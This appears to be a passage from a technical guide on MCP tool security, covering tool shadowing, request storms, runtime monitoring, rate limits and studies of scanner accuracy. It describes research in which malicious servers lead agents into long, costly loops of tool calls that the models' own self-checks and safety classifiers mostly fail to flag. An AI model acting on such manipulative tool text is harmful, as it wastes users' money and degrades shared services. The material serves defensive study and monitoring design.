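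Long prefixes can cause errors. MCP allows tool names of up to 128 characters, but the Drupal issue describes failures when a name exceeds 64 characters after Claude Code adds its prefix. One of Drupal's tools has a name of just over 50 characters, so a seven-letter server name would push it over the limit.

A prefix also doesn't stop a description from redirecting another tool, and the model may still choose a tool from an unknown publisher because its description sounds better. With **verified publishers**, the user can check that a server comes from the company it claims to represent, and an organization can allow only approved servers. This would exclude most lookalike packages, but a verified publisher can still write a harmful description or lose control of an account.

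**Separate sessions** protect against both forms of shadowing. If the agent uses the company's email server in one session and an unfamiliar server in another, neither server's definitions can influence how the model uses the other's tools. However, the agent can no longer combine the two servers in one task. A reasonable compromise is to keep servers that can send messages, spend money or read private files in separate sessions from unreviewed servers.

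The user should start a new conversation after removing a server. Li and Gao found that in all four applications, the model could still find the names of removed tools in old conversations. When the model chose one of these tools, the applications tried to call it without checking whether it still existed. The calls failed, but the model sometimes responded to the error by choosing another, unsuitable tool.

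## Detecting request storms

A request storm is visible only in an agent's traffic, so detecting one requires monitoring the agent's calls at runtime. A static scan of tool definitions, code or configuration can still find conditions that make a storm more likely.

"Request storm" is not a settled term, and three more common ones each cover part of the problem. A retry storm occurs when programs repeat failed calls and the repeats keep a service overloaded. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) lists "retry storm" among several names for an overload that continues after its original cause has gone. A runaway loop is an agent that keeps calling tools without getting closer to finishing its task. Denial of wallet refers to the damage, a huge bill. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends monitoring spending to catch both runaway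 loops and denial of wallet.

High costs and overload can occur separately. An agent that calls an expensive tool every ten seconds for a weekend makes 17,280 calls, which could cost a lot without overloading anything. A retry storm could take down a free internal service in a minute and cost very little.

### How one call becomes many

**Retries can stack** because a call often passes through several programs, each of which may retry it. The software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) names three: the code library that sends the request, the gateway and the agent's own loop. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, an overloaded database sits beneath three layers of software. Each layer makes one attempt and three retries, so one user action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. With *L* layers and *r* retries in each, the maximum is (*r* + 1)^*L* attempts.

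AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives 243 for five layers with three retries each. That is 3^5, which counts only three attempts per layer, including the first. Three retries after a first attempt would make four attempts per layer, giving 4^5, or 1,024. Anyone who sets a retry limit should therefore check whether it includes the first attempt.

Stacked retries are easy to overlook because they cost almost nothing while a service works well. If a share *q* of attempts fails at random and the layers allow *n* attempts in total, the average call needs (1 − *q*^*n*) / (1 − *q*) attempts:

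| Share of attempts that fail | One layer (up to 4 attempts) | Three layers (up to 64 attempts) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

A test on a healthy service would show no difference between the two set-ups, because they differ only in a serious outage, when the service is least able to handle the extra calls.

Retries can also keep an outage going. Suppose a service can handle 50 calls a second and normally receives 20. A brief fault makes every call fail, and each caller tries four times, so the service receives 80 calls a second. When the fault ends, the service is still receiving more calls than it can handle, so it may not recover.

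Whether the service recovers depends on how it handles the excess calls. If it rejects 30 of the 80 calls immediately and answers the other 50, then 37.5% of attempts fail. By the formula above, the average call then needs about 1.6 attempts, so the load falls to about 31 a second and the service recovers. But if it puts every call in a long queue, callers may give up before their answers arrive. The service then works on calls that nobody is waiting for, while the callers keep making all four attempts and the load stays at 80 a second.

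In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and a client that normally sent five. The client waited five seconds for each answer and retried up to five times. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server stayed overloaded after the surge when its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered when the queue could hold only 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the client waits, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds.

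Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied 22 outages at 11 organisations and found that retries had sustained more than half of them. Engineers had to reduce the load directly in more than half of the outages, for example by dropping requests. The dated incidents are from 2011 to 2021, so they show how services fail under retries but not how often agents cause such failures.

Parallel calls can cause a request storm. An agent may divide a task among ten helper agents that each make five calls at once, so the service receives 50 calls almost together. If it accepts only 20, the other 30 fail and the helpers retry them. tianpan.co describes how an agent can use up its own quota this way and spend the rest of the session on retries without completing any work. Scheduled agents can do the same if they all start on the hour. AWS has seen ordinary programs send their requests together in the first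 seconds of a minute or just after midnight.

Tools can send an agent into a loop even when none of them returns an error. Suppose a tool for changing a booking recommends checking the result, and the checking tool recommends another change whenever it finds a cheaper fare. Each recommendation is sensible, but if fares keep changing, an agent that follows both may never stop.

**Servers that provoke calls.** An attacker can also cause a storm deliberately. SAFE-MCP, a catalogue of attack techniques against MCP systems, lists this as *SAFE-T2102*, "Service Disruption via External API Flooding". The attacker manipulates agents into sending so many requests to an outside service that it slows down or starts refusing them. SAFE-MCP rates the severity as high, but states that no case in a production MCP system had been publicly reported by 9 November 2025. The closest real example it gives is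 a flaw in ChatGPT's web crawler, reported in January 2025, that an attacker could have used to flood a website. The evidence that a malicious server can provoke a storm comes from experiments.

### Two experiments with malicious servers

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested servers that gave the right result only after leading the agent through a series of unnecessary calls. The attacker could change the server but not the user's request, the model or the agent. The researchers made 185 MCP servers from the tools in two public test collections, ToolBench and BFCL, and ran 464 queries on six models in a simulated agent.

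They measured the cost in tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write and for which providers charge. The following results are for ToolBench:

| Model | Tokens written per query, normal | Tokens written per query, attacked | Increase | Task success, normal | Attack and task both succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
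| Qwen3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The largest increase was 658×, for Mistral Large on BFCL. The increases vary mainly because the models normally write different amounts. Under attack, they all wrote between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query.

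The last column counts only queries where the attack worked and the final answer was still correct. The share of correct answers under attack is therefore at least this high, and the gap between this column and the normal success rate includes queries where the attack failed. Most users would have received the right answer, so a company that checked only answers would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

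The attack also slowed other people's work on the same machines. A harmless task running alongside it lost about half its speed on average, and 66% in the worst case. The KV cache, the graphics memory where a model keeps its working data for text in progress, went from typically under 1% full to between 35% and 74%. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

Zhou and colleagues then tried several ways to detect the attack. One filter measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. The attack text had lower perplexity than some harmless tool descriptions, so the filter did not catch it. The researchers also prompted each model to check its own behaviour for anything suspicious, and gave the full record of calls to two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each of these methods flagged less than 3% of the attacks, although they often flagged an older attack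 that makes models reason at length about irrelevant problems. The safety models are designed to detect harmful content, and the only harm in these calls was their cost.

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied loops between tools by adding 14 malicious tools from three servers to the ordinary tools of two agents. The malicious tools encouraged repetition, endless refinement or unrelated extra work. One agent was a simple general-purpose program with 100 ordinary tools, chosen again for each question. The other was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant with 44 ordinary tools.

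On seven programming problems, Qwen-Code used far more tokens and time with the malicious tools:

| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, with malicious tools | Increase in tokens | Increase in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× | 2.6× |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× | 27.5× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× | 9.5× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× | 7.1× |
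| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× | 10.4× |

These increases are not comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, who counted only the tokens that the models wrote, whereas Lee and colleagues also counted the tokens that the models read. GLM-4.6 averaged 33.8 million tokens in 925 seconds, or more than 36,000 a second. No model of this size writes that fast, so most of these tokens must be text that the model read repeatedly.

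Long loops are especially expensive because the client normally sends the whole conversation, including all earlier tool results, to the model before each step. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, 20 calls add 40,000. But the model processes the first result 20 times, the second 19 times and so on, for a total of 420,000 tokens. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples this total. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the bill may grow more slowly than the token count.

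The general-purpose agent's token use rose by at most 14.6 times. The attack's effect on accuracy depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, four of the six models lost between three and eight percentage points and one gained a point. The sixth, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 70% to 27%. On the programming test HumanEval, GLM-4.7 fell from 41% to 9% and Qwen3-Coder from 30% to 3%. An organisation might therefore notice this attack through failed programming tasks but miss it in an agent that answers questions.

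Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is worse in production agents than in research prototypes. Their results fit this but do not establish it, because the two agents had different tools and worked on different problems, and Qwen-Code worked on only seven. The limits were also generous, allowing up to 1,000 turns per session and chains of up to 20 tool calls per turn.

The researchers tested only one defence, NoWait, which stops a model from writing words such as "wait" and "however" that often lead to more reasoning. It did not prevent the loops. With NoWait on, the malicious tools still increased GLM-4.7's token use on HumanEval by 13.4 times, compared with 14.6 times without it. NoWait can shorten each step, but a loop adds steps. The researchers did not test stricter limits on turns or calls.

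All the attacked models in both experiments have openly available weights and date from 2025 or earlier, so current commercial models may react differently.

### What a static scan can flag

A static scan can look for missing limits and for tools that direct the model to each other:

| Warning sign | Where to look | Why it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No rate limit | Server code, gateway settings | Another program may apply one |
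| Unlimited retries or no timeout | Server code | A library may set its own limit |
| No paging | Input schema of a tool that lists or searches | The list may always be short |
| No cap on result size | Server code | The client may shorten long results |
| Tools that direct the model to each other | Descriptions | The tools may need to run in that order |

For paging, the scanner can check whether a tool such as `list_invoices` has an argument for the number of results or the next page, and whether the schema sets a maximum for the number of results. A maximum of 100 in the schema helps only if the server or client rejects larger numbers, so the scanner should also look for that check in the code. Without paging, one call could return every invoice the company has sent, and the model would process them all again at each later step.

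The scanner can look for possible loops by drawing an arrow from each tool to every tool named in its description as the next one to use. It then follows the arrows and reports any path that returns to its starting tool. The two context7 tools described earlier, one of which looks up an identifier that the other uses, would produce one arrow and no loop.

This check has to include tools on the same server. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists a scanner alert, E002, for descriptions that refer to another server's tool, but a loop among one server's own tools would not trigger it. Alert E003 covers instructions that interfere with what the agent is doing, so it might catch a tool whose description tells the agent to run it before every answer.

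Even a complete map of the descriptions can miss a loop, because a tool's results can also direct the model to another tool. Both experiments used such results, which a server sends only after a call. Pinning, which compares a definition with its approved version, could still help against the attack by Zhou and colleagues. They edited the descriptions of the tools' arguments, so pinning the whole definition would raise an alarm if a server switched to the malicious version after approval.

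### Scanners that test for storms

Few scanners document anything like a test for request storms. Snyk highlights prompt injection, tool poisoning, tool shadowing and toxic flows as the MCP risks its *Agent Scan* detects, but not request storms. Cisco's "readiness" scan checks code for problems such as those with timeouts and retries. This covers some static warning signs, but the scan makes no calls, so it cannot show how a server behaves under load.

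Akto, a security company, claims that its product simulates rapid bursts of calls and flags tools that do not slow them down. It says the product also monitors live traffic and raises an alert when an agent calls tools too often. These claims come from a sales page that gives no evidence of how well the test works.

A burst test can itself be a small request storm that overloads a weak server, runs up charges or breaks an outside service's rules. A team should therefore run it on a test copy or with the operator's permission, and exclude tools that send messages or spend money. A server that passes has a working rate limit for the account and speed tested. The test doesn't show whether an agent would ever send such a burst.

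### Watching the traffic

A runtime check should run in the client or in a gateway that handles all of the agent's calls, because a storm spread over ten servers may look normal to each of them. Four measurements are useful:

| Measurement | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute or hour | Sudden bursts | A few calls with very long text |
| Same tool with the same arguments | Simple retries | Retries with small changes |
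| Repeated sequences of tools | Loops between tools | Loops mixed with other calls |
| Spending per task or hour | Expensive storms of any kind | Storms on free services |

**Calls per minute** needs a threshold. Suppose that an agent makes six calls a minute on average and that they arrive independently at a constant rate. The number of calls in a minute then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *n* calls is

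e^(−6) × 6^*n* / *n*!.

Adding up this probability for every *n* from 15 upwards gives about 0.14%. A day has 1,440 minutes, so an alarm at 15 calls would go off by chance about twice a day for each agent, or about 200 times a day for 100 agents. With a threshold of 20 calls, the 100 agents together would cause fewer than one false alarm a day.

Real agents are burstier than this because they make several calls in quick succession and then wait for the user. Suppose an agent is idle in half of all minutes and averages 12 calls in each of the others. Its overall average is still six, but it now makes 15 or more calls in about 11% of minutes, which causes about 164 false alarms a day instead of two. A safer threshold is therefore one based on the agent's own records, such as a level it exceeded in only one minute in 10,000 of normal use.

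Counting calls over a single time window is not enough. An agent stuck in a loop at 14 calls a minute would never reach a threshold of 15 a minute, yet it would make 840 calls an hour instead of the usual 360. A second alarm at 500 calls an hour would catch it in about 36 minutes.

**Repeated calls** are easy to count if the monitor stores a hash of each call's tool name and arguments. Some repetition is normal, such as an agent checking every minute whether a long job has finished. The monitor can allow this for particular tools and set a limit for the rest. Exact matching fails when the model changes an argument each time, as the travel agent with the rejected date might do. To catch such cases, the monitor can also count how often the same tool returns the same error within one task.

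**Loops** appear in the sequence of tool names. After each call, the monitor checks whether the last *k* names match the *k* names before them, for every *k* up to, say, ten. The sequence search, read, check, search, read, check matches at *k* = 3. A single unrelated call in the middle would break the match. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, malicious tools often cost at least as much when the agent also had ordinary tools as they did alone. The researchers suspect that calls to the ordinary tools made the loops harder to recognise. A more robust method is to count how often the agent returns to each tool during a task, whatever it does in between.

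Legitimate work can also be repetitive. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests and edits again, perhaps 20 times. The monitor can check for progress, such as a falling number of failed tests, but it should take its evidence from a source that the suspected server does not control. Zhou and colleagues say their detection rates were low partly because the resource-intensive steps looked like a necessary part of using the tool.

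**Spending** is the most important measurement against that attack, which was limited to six tool calls per query, too few to trigger any of the alarms above. In most cases those calls produced more than 60,000 tokens, while the models normally wrote at most about 1,300, so even a loose limit on tokens per task would have revealed the attack. The monitor should count what the model reads and writes, plus any tool fees.

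### Limiting the calls

An agent may make hundreds of calls before anyone responds to an alarm, so the client or gateway also needs automatic limits.

**A token bucket** allows short bursts but limits the average rate. Its tokens are permits to make a call and have nothing to do with the tokens that models read. The bucket holds up to *b* permits and gains *r* new ones per second until it is full. Each call uses one permit, and a call that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fail. At the start of any period the bucket contains at most *b* permits, and in *t* seconds it gains at most *rt*, so the agent can make no more than

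*b* + *rt*

calls in that time. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, an agent could make ten calls at once but no more than 40 in a minute or 1,810 in an hour.

This limit applies to each bucket, so 100 agents with separate buckets could still make 1,000 calls at once. Prompt Security, a vendor, recommends limiting spending, simultaneous calls and the number of requests for each user and each customer organisation. A shared bucket for each outside service would add protection against many agents calling it at once.

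Retries can have their own bucket of permits. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the company's code libraries take permits from a bucket for each retry and return permits when requests succeed. Calls can retry freely during a short disturbance, but in a long outage nothing succeeds, so the bucket stays empty and retries stop adding to the load. Google suggests a similar limit, such as 60 retries a minute for a whole program, after which calls fail without being retried.

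**Retrying at fewer layers** would prevent this multiplication. tianpan.co recommends no more than two or three retries in total for any operation, so if the code library makes three, the gateway and the agent should make none. That reduces the maximum in Google's example from 64 attempts to four. AWS also recommends retrying at only one layer. For an agent, the code library is usually a good place to retry after brief network faults, because it can do so without running the model again. Errors in the arguments need to go to the model, since repeating the same wrong date will never work.

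Some calls should not be retried automatically. If a payment goes through but the tool's response is lost, a retry could repeat the payment. AWS considers such retries safe only if the service guarantees that a repeated request has no further effect.

**Backoff with a random delay** spreads retries over time. The caller might wait up to one second before the first retry, up to two before the second and up to four before the third, choosing a random moment within each limit. If 1,000 agents lost contact with a service at the same time and all retried together, they could overload it again. Random delays would spread their third retries over four seconds, at about 250 a second. Backoff does not reduce the number of retries, so it also needs a retry limit. Delays also help agents that run on a schedule. AWS gives each machine a fixed delay for scheduled work, instead of a new random one each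 time, so that any overload follows a regular pattern that engineers can recognise.

**A circuit breaker** stops all calls to a service when too many have failed. In the usual design, it lets a trial call through after a while and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. AWS warns that circuit breakers are hard to test and can make recovery much slower, and it prefers a token bucket for retries. An agent that can't use one tool may try another, so the error message should state that the service is temporarily unavailable and that the agent should stop or ask the user.

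An ordinary circuit breaker would not stop Zhou and colleagues' attack, because circuit breakers react to failures and these calls eventually return the right result. They tested caps on tokens and tool calls instead. The caps limited resource use, but the attack still worked on most models because it adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible.

A token cap still limits the bill, since a query that stops at 5,000 tokens cannot run to 80,000. But the cap has to be close to normal use. Mistral Large averaged 127 output tokens per ToolBench query, so a cap of 5,000 would let an attacker increase its output almost 40 times. A cap of 1,000 would be much safer for that model, but Seed 32B averaged 1,298 tokens on the same queries without any attack, so it would lose much of its legitimate work.

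## How often scanners are right

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, published in July 2026, Chen, An and colleagues ran existing scanners on MCPZoo, their collection of 64,611 different MCP servers. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts that the researchers checked by hand were correct. Different scanners also gave clearly inconsistent results. The researchers got more than 37,000 of the servers running, with the help of AI agents that repaired servers which failed to start.

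Flagging 97% of servers does not help anyone choose between them. If the figure counts every server that at least one scanner flagged, combining the scanners also raised it. Five scanners that each flagged a random half of the servers would together flag 96.9%.

A server with ten alerts is risky even if only one of them is correct, so the manual check does not show that fewer than half of the servers are risky. The check measures only precision. To measure recall, researchers need servers whose faults they already know, and they usually get these by planting the faults themselves.

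### Tests with planted faults

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 places where an attacker can hide something. They scanned the servers with MCP-Scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. MCP-Scan caught four of the 120. Six of the categories concern the server itself and its tools:

| Where the attack was | MCP-Scan, caught out of 10 | AI-Infra-Guard, caught out of 10 |
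|---|---:|---:|
| Server's name and documentation | 0 | 0 |
| Launch configuration | 0 | 8 |
| Start-up code | 0 | 10 |
| Tool definitions | 4 | 4 |
| Tool code | 0 | 7 |
| Tool results | 0 | 2 |

The other six concern the documents and ready-made prompts that a server can also supply. MCP-Scan caught nothing in these six. AI-Infra-Guard caught all 20 servers with malicious code behind a document or prompt, but none of the ten with misleading descriptions of documents.

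MCP-Scan's overall recall of 3% understates how well it detects the attacks it looks for, because it mainly checked tool descriptions and most of the attacks were elsewhere. On tool definitions, the two scanners did equally well, each detecting four out of ten malicious servers. With so few servers, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 17% to 69%.

These results are out of date, because both scanners have changed since the test and AI-Infra-Guard used GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken. The test included no harmless servers, so it didn't measure precision or the false positive rate. Scanning a server with a language model cost about $0.50 and took about ten minutes in the test. At that rate, scanning 100 servers one after another would have taken almost 17 hours.

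A more recent test of Cisco's MCP scanner did include harmless sessions. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, made 82 altered versions of real MCP servers to imitate compromised packages. An agent then worked with altered and unaltered servers, with a fresh container for each session. Cisco's scanner read the tool lists from 1,907 sessions. King and colleagues left out 36 of these, mostly because it was unclear whether an attack had taken effect. The counts in the second row follow from the published rate:

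| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An attack took effect | 116 | 615 | 731 |
| No attack took effect | 186 | 954 | 1,140 |

Scanning flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect (the recall) and 16.3% of the sessions in which none did (the false positive rate). Attacks took effect in 38.4% of flagged sessions and 39.1% of all sessions, so checking the flagged sessions would have found attacks about as often as checking sessions at random.

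The ratio of recall *r* to false positive rate *f* shows how much an alert is worth, however common the faults are. If odds are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault, then

odds after an alert = odds before it × *r*/*f*.

Here *r*/*f* is 0.159/0.163, or about 0.98, which is close to the ratio of 1 that would leave the odds unchanged. The invented scanner in the first section, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, has a ratio of 16.

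Much of the poor result comes from the scanner reading only tool definitions. In 52 of the 82 altered servers, only the behaviour had changed. Their tool lists were identical to the originals, so no scan of definitions could have detected the attack. In others, the definitions contained hostile instructions, but in wording that Cisco's rules don't match.

King and colleagues also ran the scanner offline with only its pattern rules. This mode leaves out the language model engine, Cisco's online service and the separate source code scan, so the figures do not apply to the full product. The reported false positive rate may be too high. If an agent loaded a poisoned tool but never used it, the session counted as attack-free, and an alert about that tool counted as false even though the definition was poisoned. The 731 attacks came from at most 82 altered servers, and the rules always give the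 same answer for the same tool list, so the effective sample is smaller than 731.

The same study tested detectors that read a record of the session, such as the files the tools opened and the connections they attempted. A version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B trained for this task found 98.1% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. The pattern rules caught only one attack that the model missed. But the comparison is uneven, because the model had trained on other sessions from the same collection and could judge a session only after it had ended, when the damage might already be done.

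The detector that King and colleagues tested may have learned some details of the test rather than the general signs of an attack. They measured how often it gave a malicious session a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. For kinds of attack missing from its training, the rate was 0.92. It fell to 0.76 after they hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained the detector.

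Falco, a widely used security monitor for Linux, had perfect recall in this study because it flagged every session. Its default rules treat actions such as opening a command shell as suspicious, and the agent did this all the time.

### Precision by kind of fault

A scanner's overall precision can hide large differences between its rules. Kraishan ran 31 patterns in eight classes on the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry, and the patterns produced 4,719 findings. Kraishan then checked 42 findings from each class, except for tool poisoning, which had none:

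| Kind of fault | Correct out of 42 | Precision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 93% | 81–98% |
| Caller's login token passed to another service | 33 | 79% | 64–88% |
| Server open to the network without a login | 30 | 71% | 56–83% |
| Server fetches any address it receives | 30 | 71% | 56–83% |
| Poorly protected passwords or keys | 16 | 38% | 25–53% |
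| Broader permissions than necessary | 10 | 24% | 13–39% |
| Command injection | 7 | 17% | 8–31% |

Scanners that match text patterns are rarely wrong about a missing version number, because it is visible in a single line of a package file. Command injection, in which outside text becomes part of a system command, depends on where the program later sends a value, which these scanners cannot trace.

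Across the seven classes, 56% of the checked findings were correct. Kraishan took the same number of findings from each class, though some faults were far more common than others. The precision would be about 68% if each class were weighted by the number of servers with that kind of finding.

The census uses these figures to correct its estimates of how common each fault is. If the scanner flags *k* of *n* servers for a fault, then

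corrected share = (*k*/*n*) × precision.

For command injection, the scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers, or 1.06%. Multiplying by its precision of 7/42 lowers this to 0.18%, or about 25 servers. Correcting the other figures the same way lowers the share of servers open to the network from 9.57% to 6.83%, and the share with any serious fault from 11.14% to roughly 7.6%.

The formula applies the precision of single findings to whole servers. A server with several findings is more likely to have at least one real fault, so the corrected share may be too low. The formula also doesn't account for faults the scanner missed, and there may be many. Kraishan checked 120 files without findings and found real faults in two, or 1.7%. The scan covered almost 249,000 files, nearly all without findings. If the 120 were typical, the scanner missed faults in about 4,000 files, which is nearly as many as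 all its findings, right and wrong. At the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.5%, it would still have missed faults in about 1,200 files.

One person made all these judgements, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. As precautions, Kraishan used written rules for each class, mixed the order of the findings so that the reviewer's standards would not drift, and counted doubtful cases as false alarms.

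Li and Gao report much higher precision for flaws in code. Their scanner, MCPInspect, flagged 377 servers on the catalogue mcp.so as vulnerable. They checked 41 of these and confirmed 37, or 90%, with a confidence interval of about 77% to 96%. By contrast, *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser's study for the security company Trend Micro, covers more than 19,000 server repositories and reports that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI identified were exploitable.

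Both the scanners and the standards for a correct alert differed. Li and Gao accepted a finding if a tool's argument reached a dangerous function unchecked. A flaw can meet that standard and still be useless to an attacker, for example because the server runs in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. Comparing two published precision figures therefore requires knowing what each reviewer was asked to confirm.

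These figures concern code and configuration. There is much less evidence about alerts on tool descriptions. The clearest result is still Cankurt's, in which six of 27 alerts were genuine concerns and none revealed hidden instructions.

### How common poisoned tools are

Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned tools on any of the 14,353 servers. If it had read every tool definition and recognised every hidden instruction, the true share of servers with poisoned tools would be below 0.027%, or about one in 3,700, with 95% confidence.

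The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, which alone raises the limit to about 0.09%. Patterns also miss disguised or reworded instructions. If these patterns had a recall of 16%, like Cisco's in the test by King and colleagues, the limit would be about 0.57%, or one repository in 175.

Kraishan wrote the patterns to ignore docstrings, the explanatory notes inside Python functions. Python servers often use docstrings as their tool descriptions, so if the rule also applied to the recovered definitions, the scanner would have skipped much of the text it was supposed to check.

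Kraishan concludes that obvious poisoning of the kind seen in published demonstrations does not occur at a measurable rate in the registry. That seems reasonable for the definitions the scanner could read, but the result provides little evidence about attackers who tried to hide their instructions.

Using MCPInspect, Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions on 18 servers in four unofficial catalogues. The tool searched for labels that draw a model's attention and for variations on a typical hostile command, made by replacing each word with synonyms. It flagged nine servers on MCP Store, six on mcp.so, two on MCP Market and one on Pulse MCP. The 18 servers are about 0.06% of the roughly 31,000 entries it could analyse, some of which are duplicates.

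Most of the 18 were demonstrations of attacks, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Such alerts are correct if the user wants to know whether a description contains hostile instructions, which these do, but counting these servers as attacks would exaggerate the danger. Li and Gao collected their servers a year before Kraishan, from different catalogues, and used different patterns, so the two results do not contradict each other.

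Estimates of how many servers have any security fault vary far more:

| What the study counted | Share of servers |
|---|---:|
| Any risk that existing scanners reported (MCPZoo) | 96.9% |
| Any match with the 31 patterns (registry census) | 15.2% |
| Serious faults after correction (registry census) | about 7.6% |
| General vulnerabilities (an earlier study of 1,899 servers) | 7.2% |
| Vulnerable code (MCPInspect, four catalogues) | 2.7% |

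The highest figure is about 36 times the lowest. Kraishan, who cites the study of 1,899 servers, suggests that such differences may be due as much to the scanners as to the servers, and the MCPZoo result supports this. A reported share of "vulnerable" servers means little unless the scanner's precision is also known.

### False alarms when faults are rare

If poisoned tools are rare, even a very good scanner will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one tool in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Among 100,000 tools, it would catch 95 of the 100 poisoned ones but also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or about 4.5%, would be correct.

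The following table gives the precision of this scanner for different shares of bad tools, and of another with the same recall but a much lower false positive rate:

| Share of tools that are bad | Precision, false positive rate 2% | Precision, false positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. With one bad tool in 1,000 and a false positive rate of 2%, a scanner that caught every bad tool would still have a precision of only 4.8%. Developers who want more useful alerts should therefore lower the false positive rate first, although this often means missing more attacks.

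Alerts are still useful at a precision of 4.5%. A flagged tool is about 45 times as likely to be bad as one chosen at random. A reviewer would expect to find one bad tool in every 22 alerts, but would have to read about 1,000 definitions to find one without the scanner.

A clean result can look more impressive than it is, because most tools are harmless to begin with. In the example, a tool has a 99.9% probability of being harmless before the scan. The scanner leaves 97,907 tools unflagged, five of which are bad, so the probability for an unflagged tool is 99.995%. Even if a scanner never flagged anything, 99.9% of the tools it passed would be harmless.

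### Disagreement between scanners

The best figures on scanner disagreement come from agent skills. Skills are not tool definitions, but they often contain a similar mix of plain-language instructions and code.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public catalogue for the agent OpenClaw. The first, VirusTotal, combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs. The second looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, examines a skill's instructions and the abilities it claims.

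The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. For any two scanners, the skills both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills either flagged. If two scanners had each flagged 100 skills, for example, they would have had at most about 19 in common. All three flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the catalogue, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners look at different kinds of risk and are not faulty. ClawHub's own automatic review gives this some support. It classed 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that the review classed as merely suspicious.

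However, this review is not an independent check, because a language model did almost all of it and received the three scanners' results as part of its evidence. Its verdicts will therefore tend to agree with whichever scanner it gives the most weight. The researchers also work for either NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw. Without human labels, the study cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from specialisation and how much from mistakes. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are automatic and plan to add human ones.

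Someone who uses two scanners has to decide what to do when only one of them raises an alert. Suppose that each has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, that they make their mistakes independently, and that 2% of tools are bad:

| When to raise an alert | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One scanner, used alone | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Either of the two flags the tool | 96% | 9.75% | 17% |
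| Both flag the tool | 64% | 0.25% | 84% |

Requiring scanners to agree works badly if they look for different things. If all three scanners on ClawHub had to agree, they would have caught at most 14 of the 206 skills in the malicious group, because SkillSpector flagged no more than that. Real scanners may also share mistakes. Two sets of pattern rules that both react to the word "must" would both flag many harmless tools, so the precision would be lower than in the table.

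Even the same company's scanner can give opposite results in different tests. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compares several scanners on 80 malicious skills and what the published rates imply were 60 harmless ones:

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | *r*/*f* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YARA pattern rules | 91% | 82% | 1.1 |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 91% | 55% | 1.7 |
| Cisco's skill scanner with a language model | 85% | 67% | 1.3 |
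| The study's own system | 85% | 8% | 10 |

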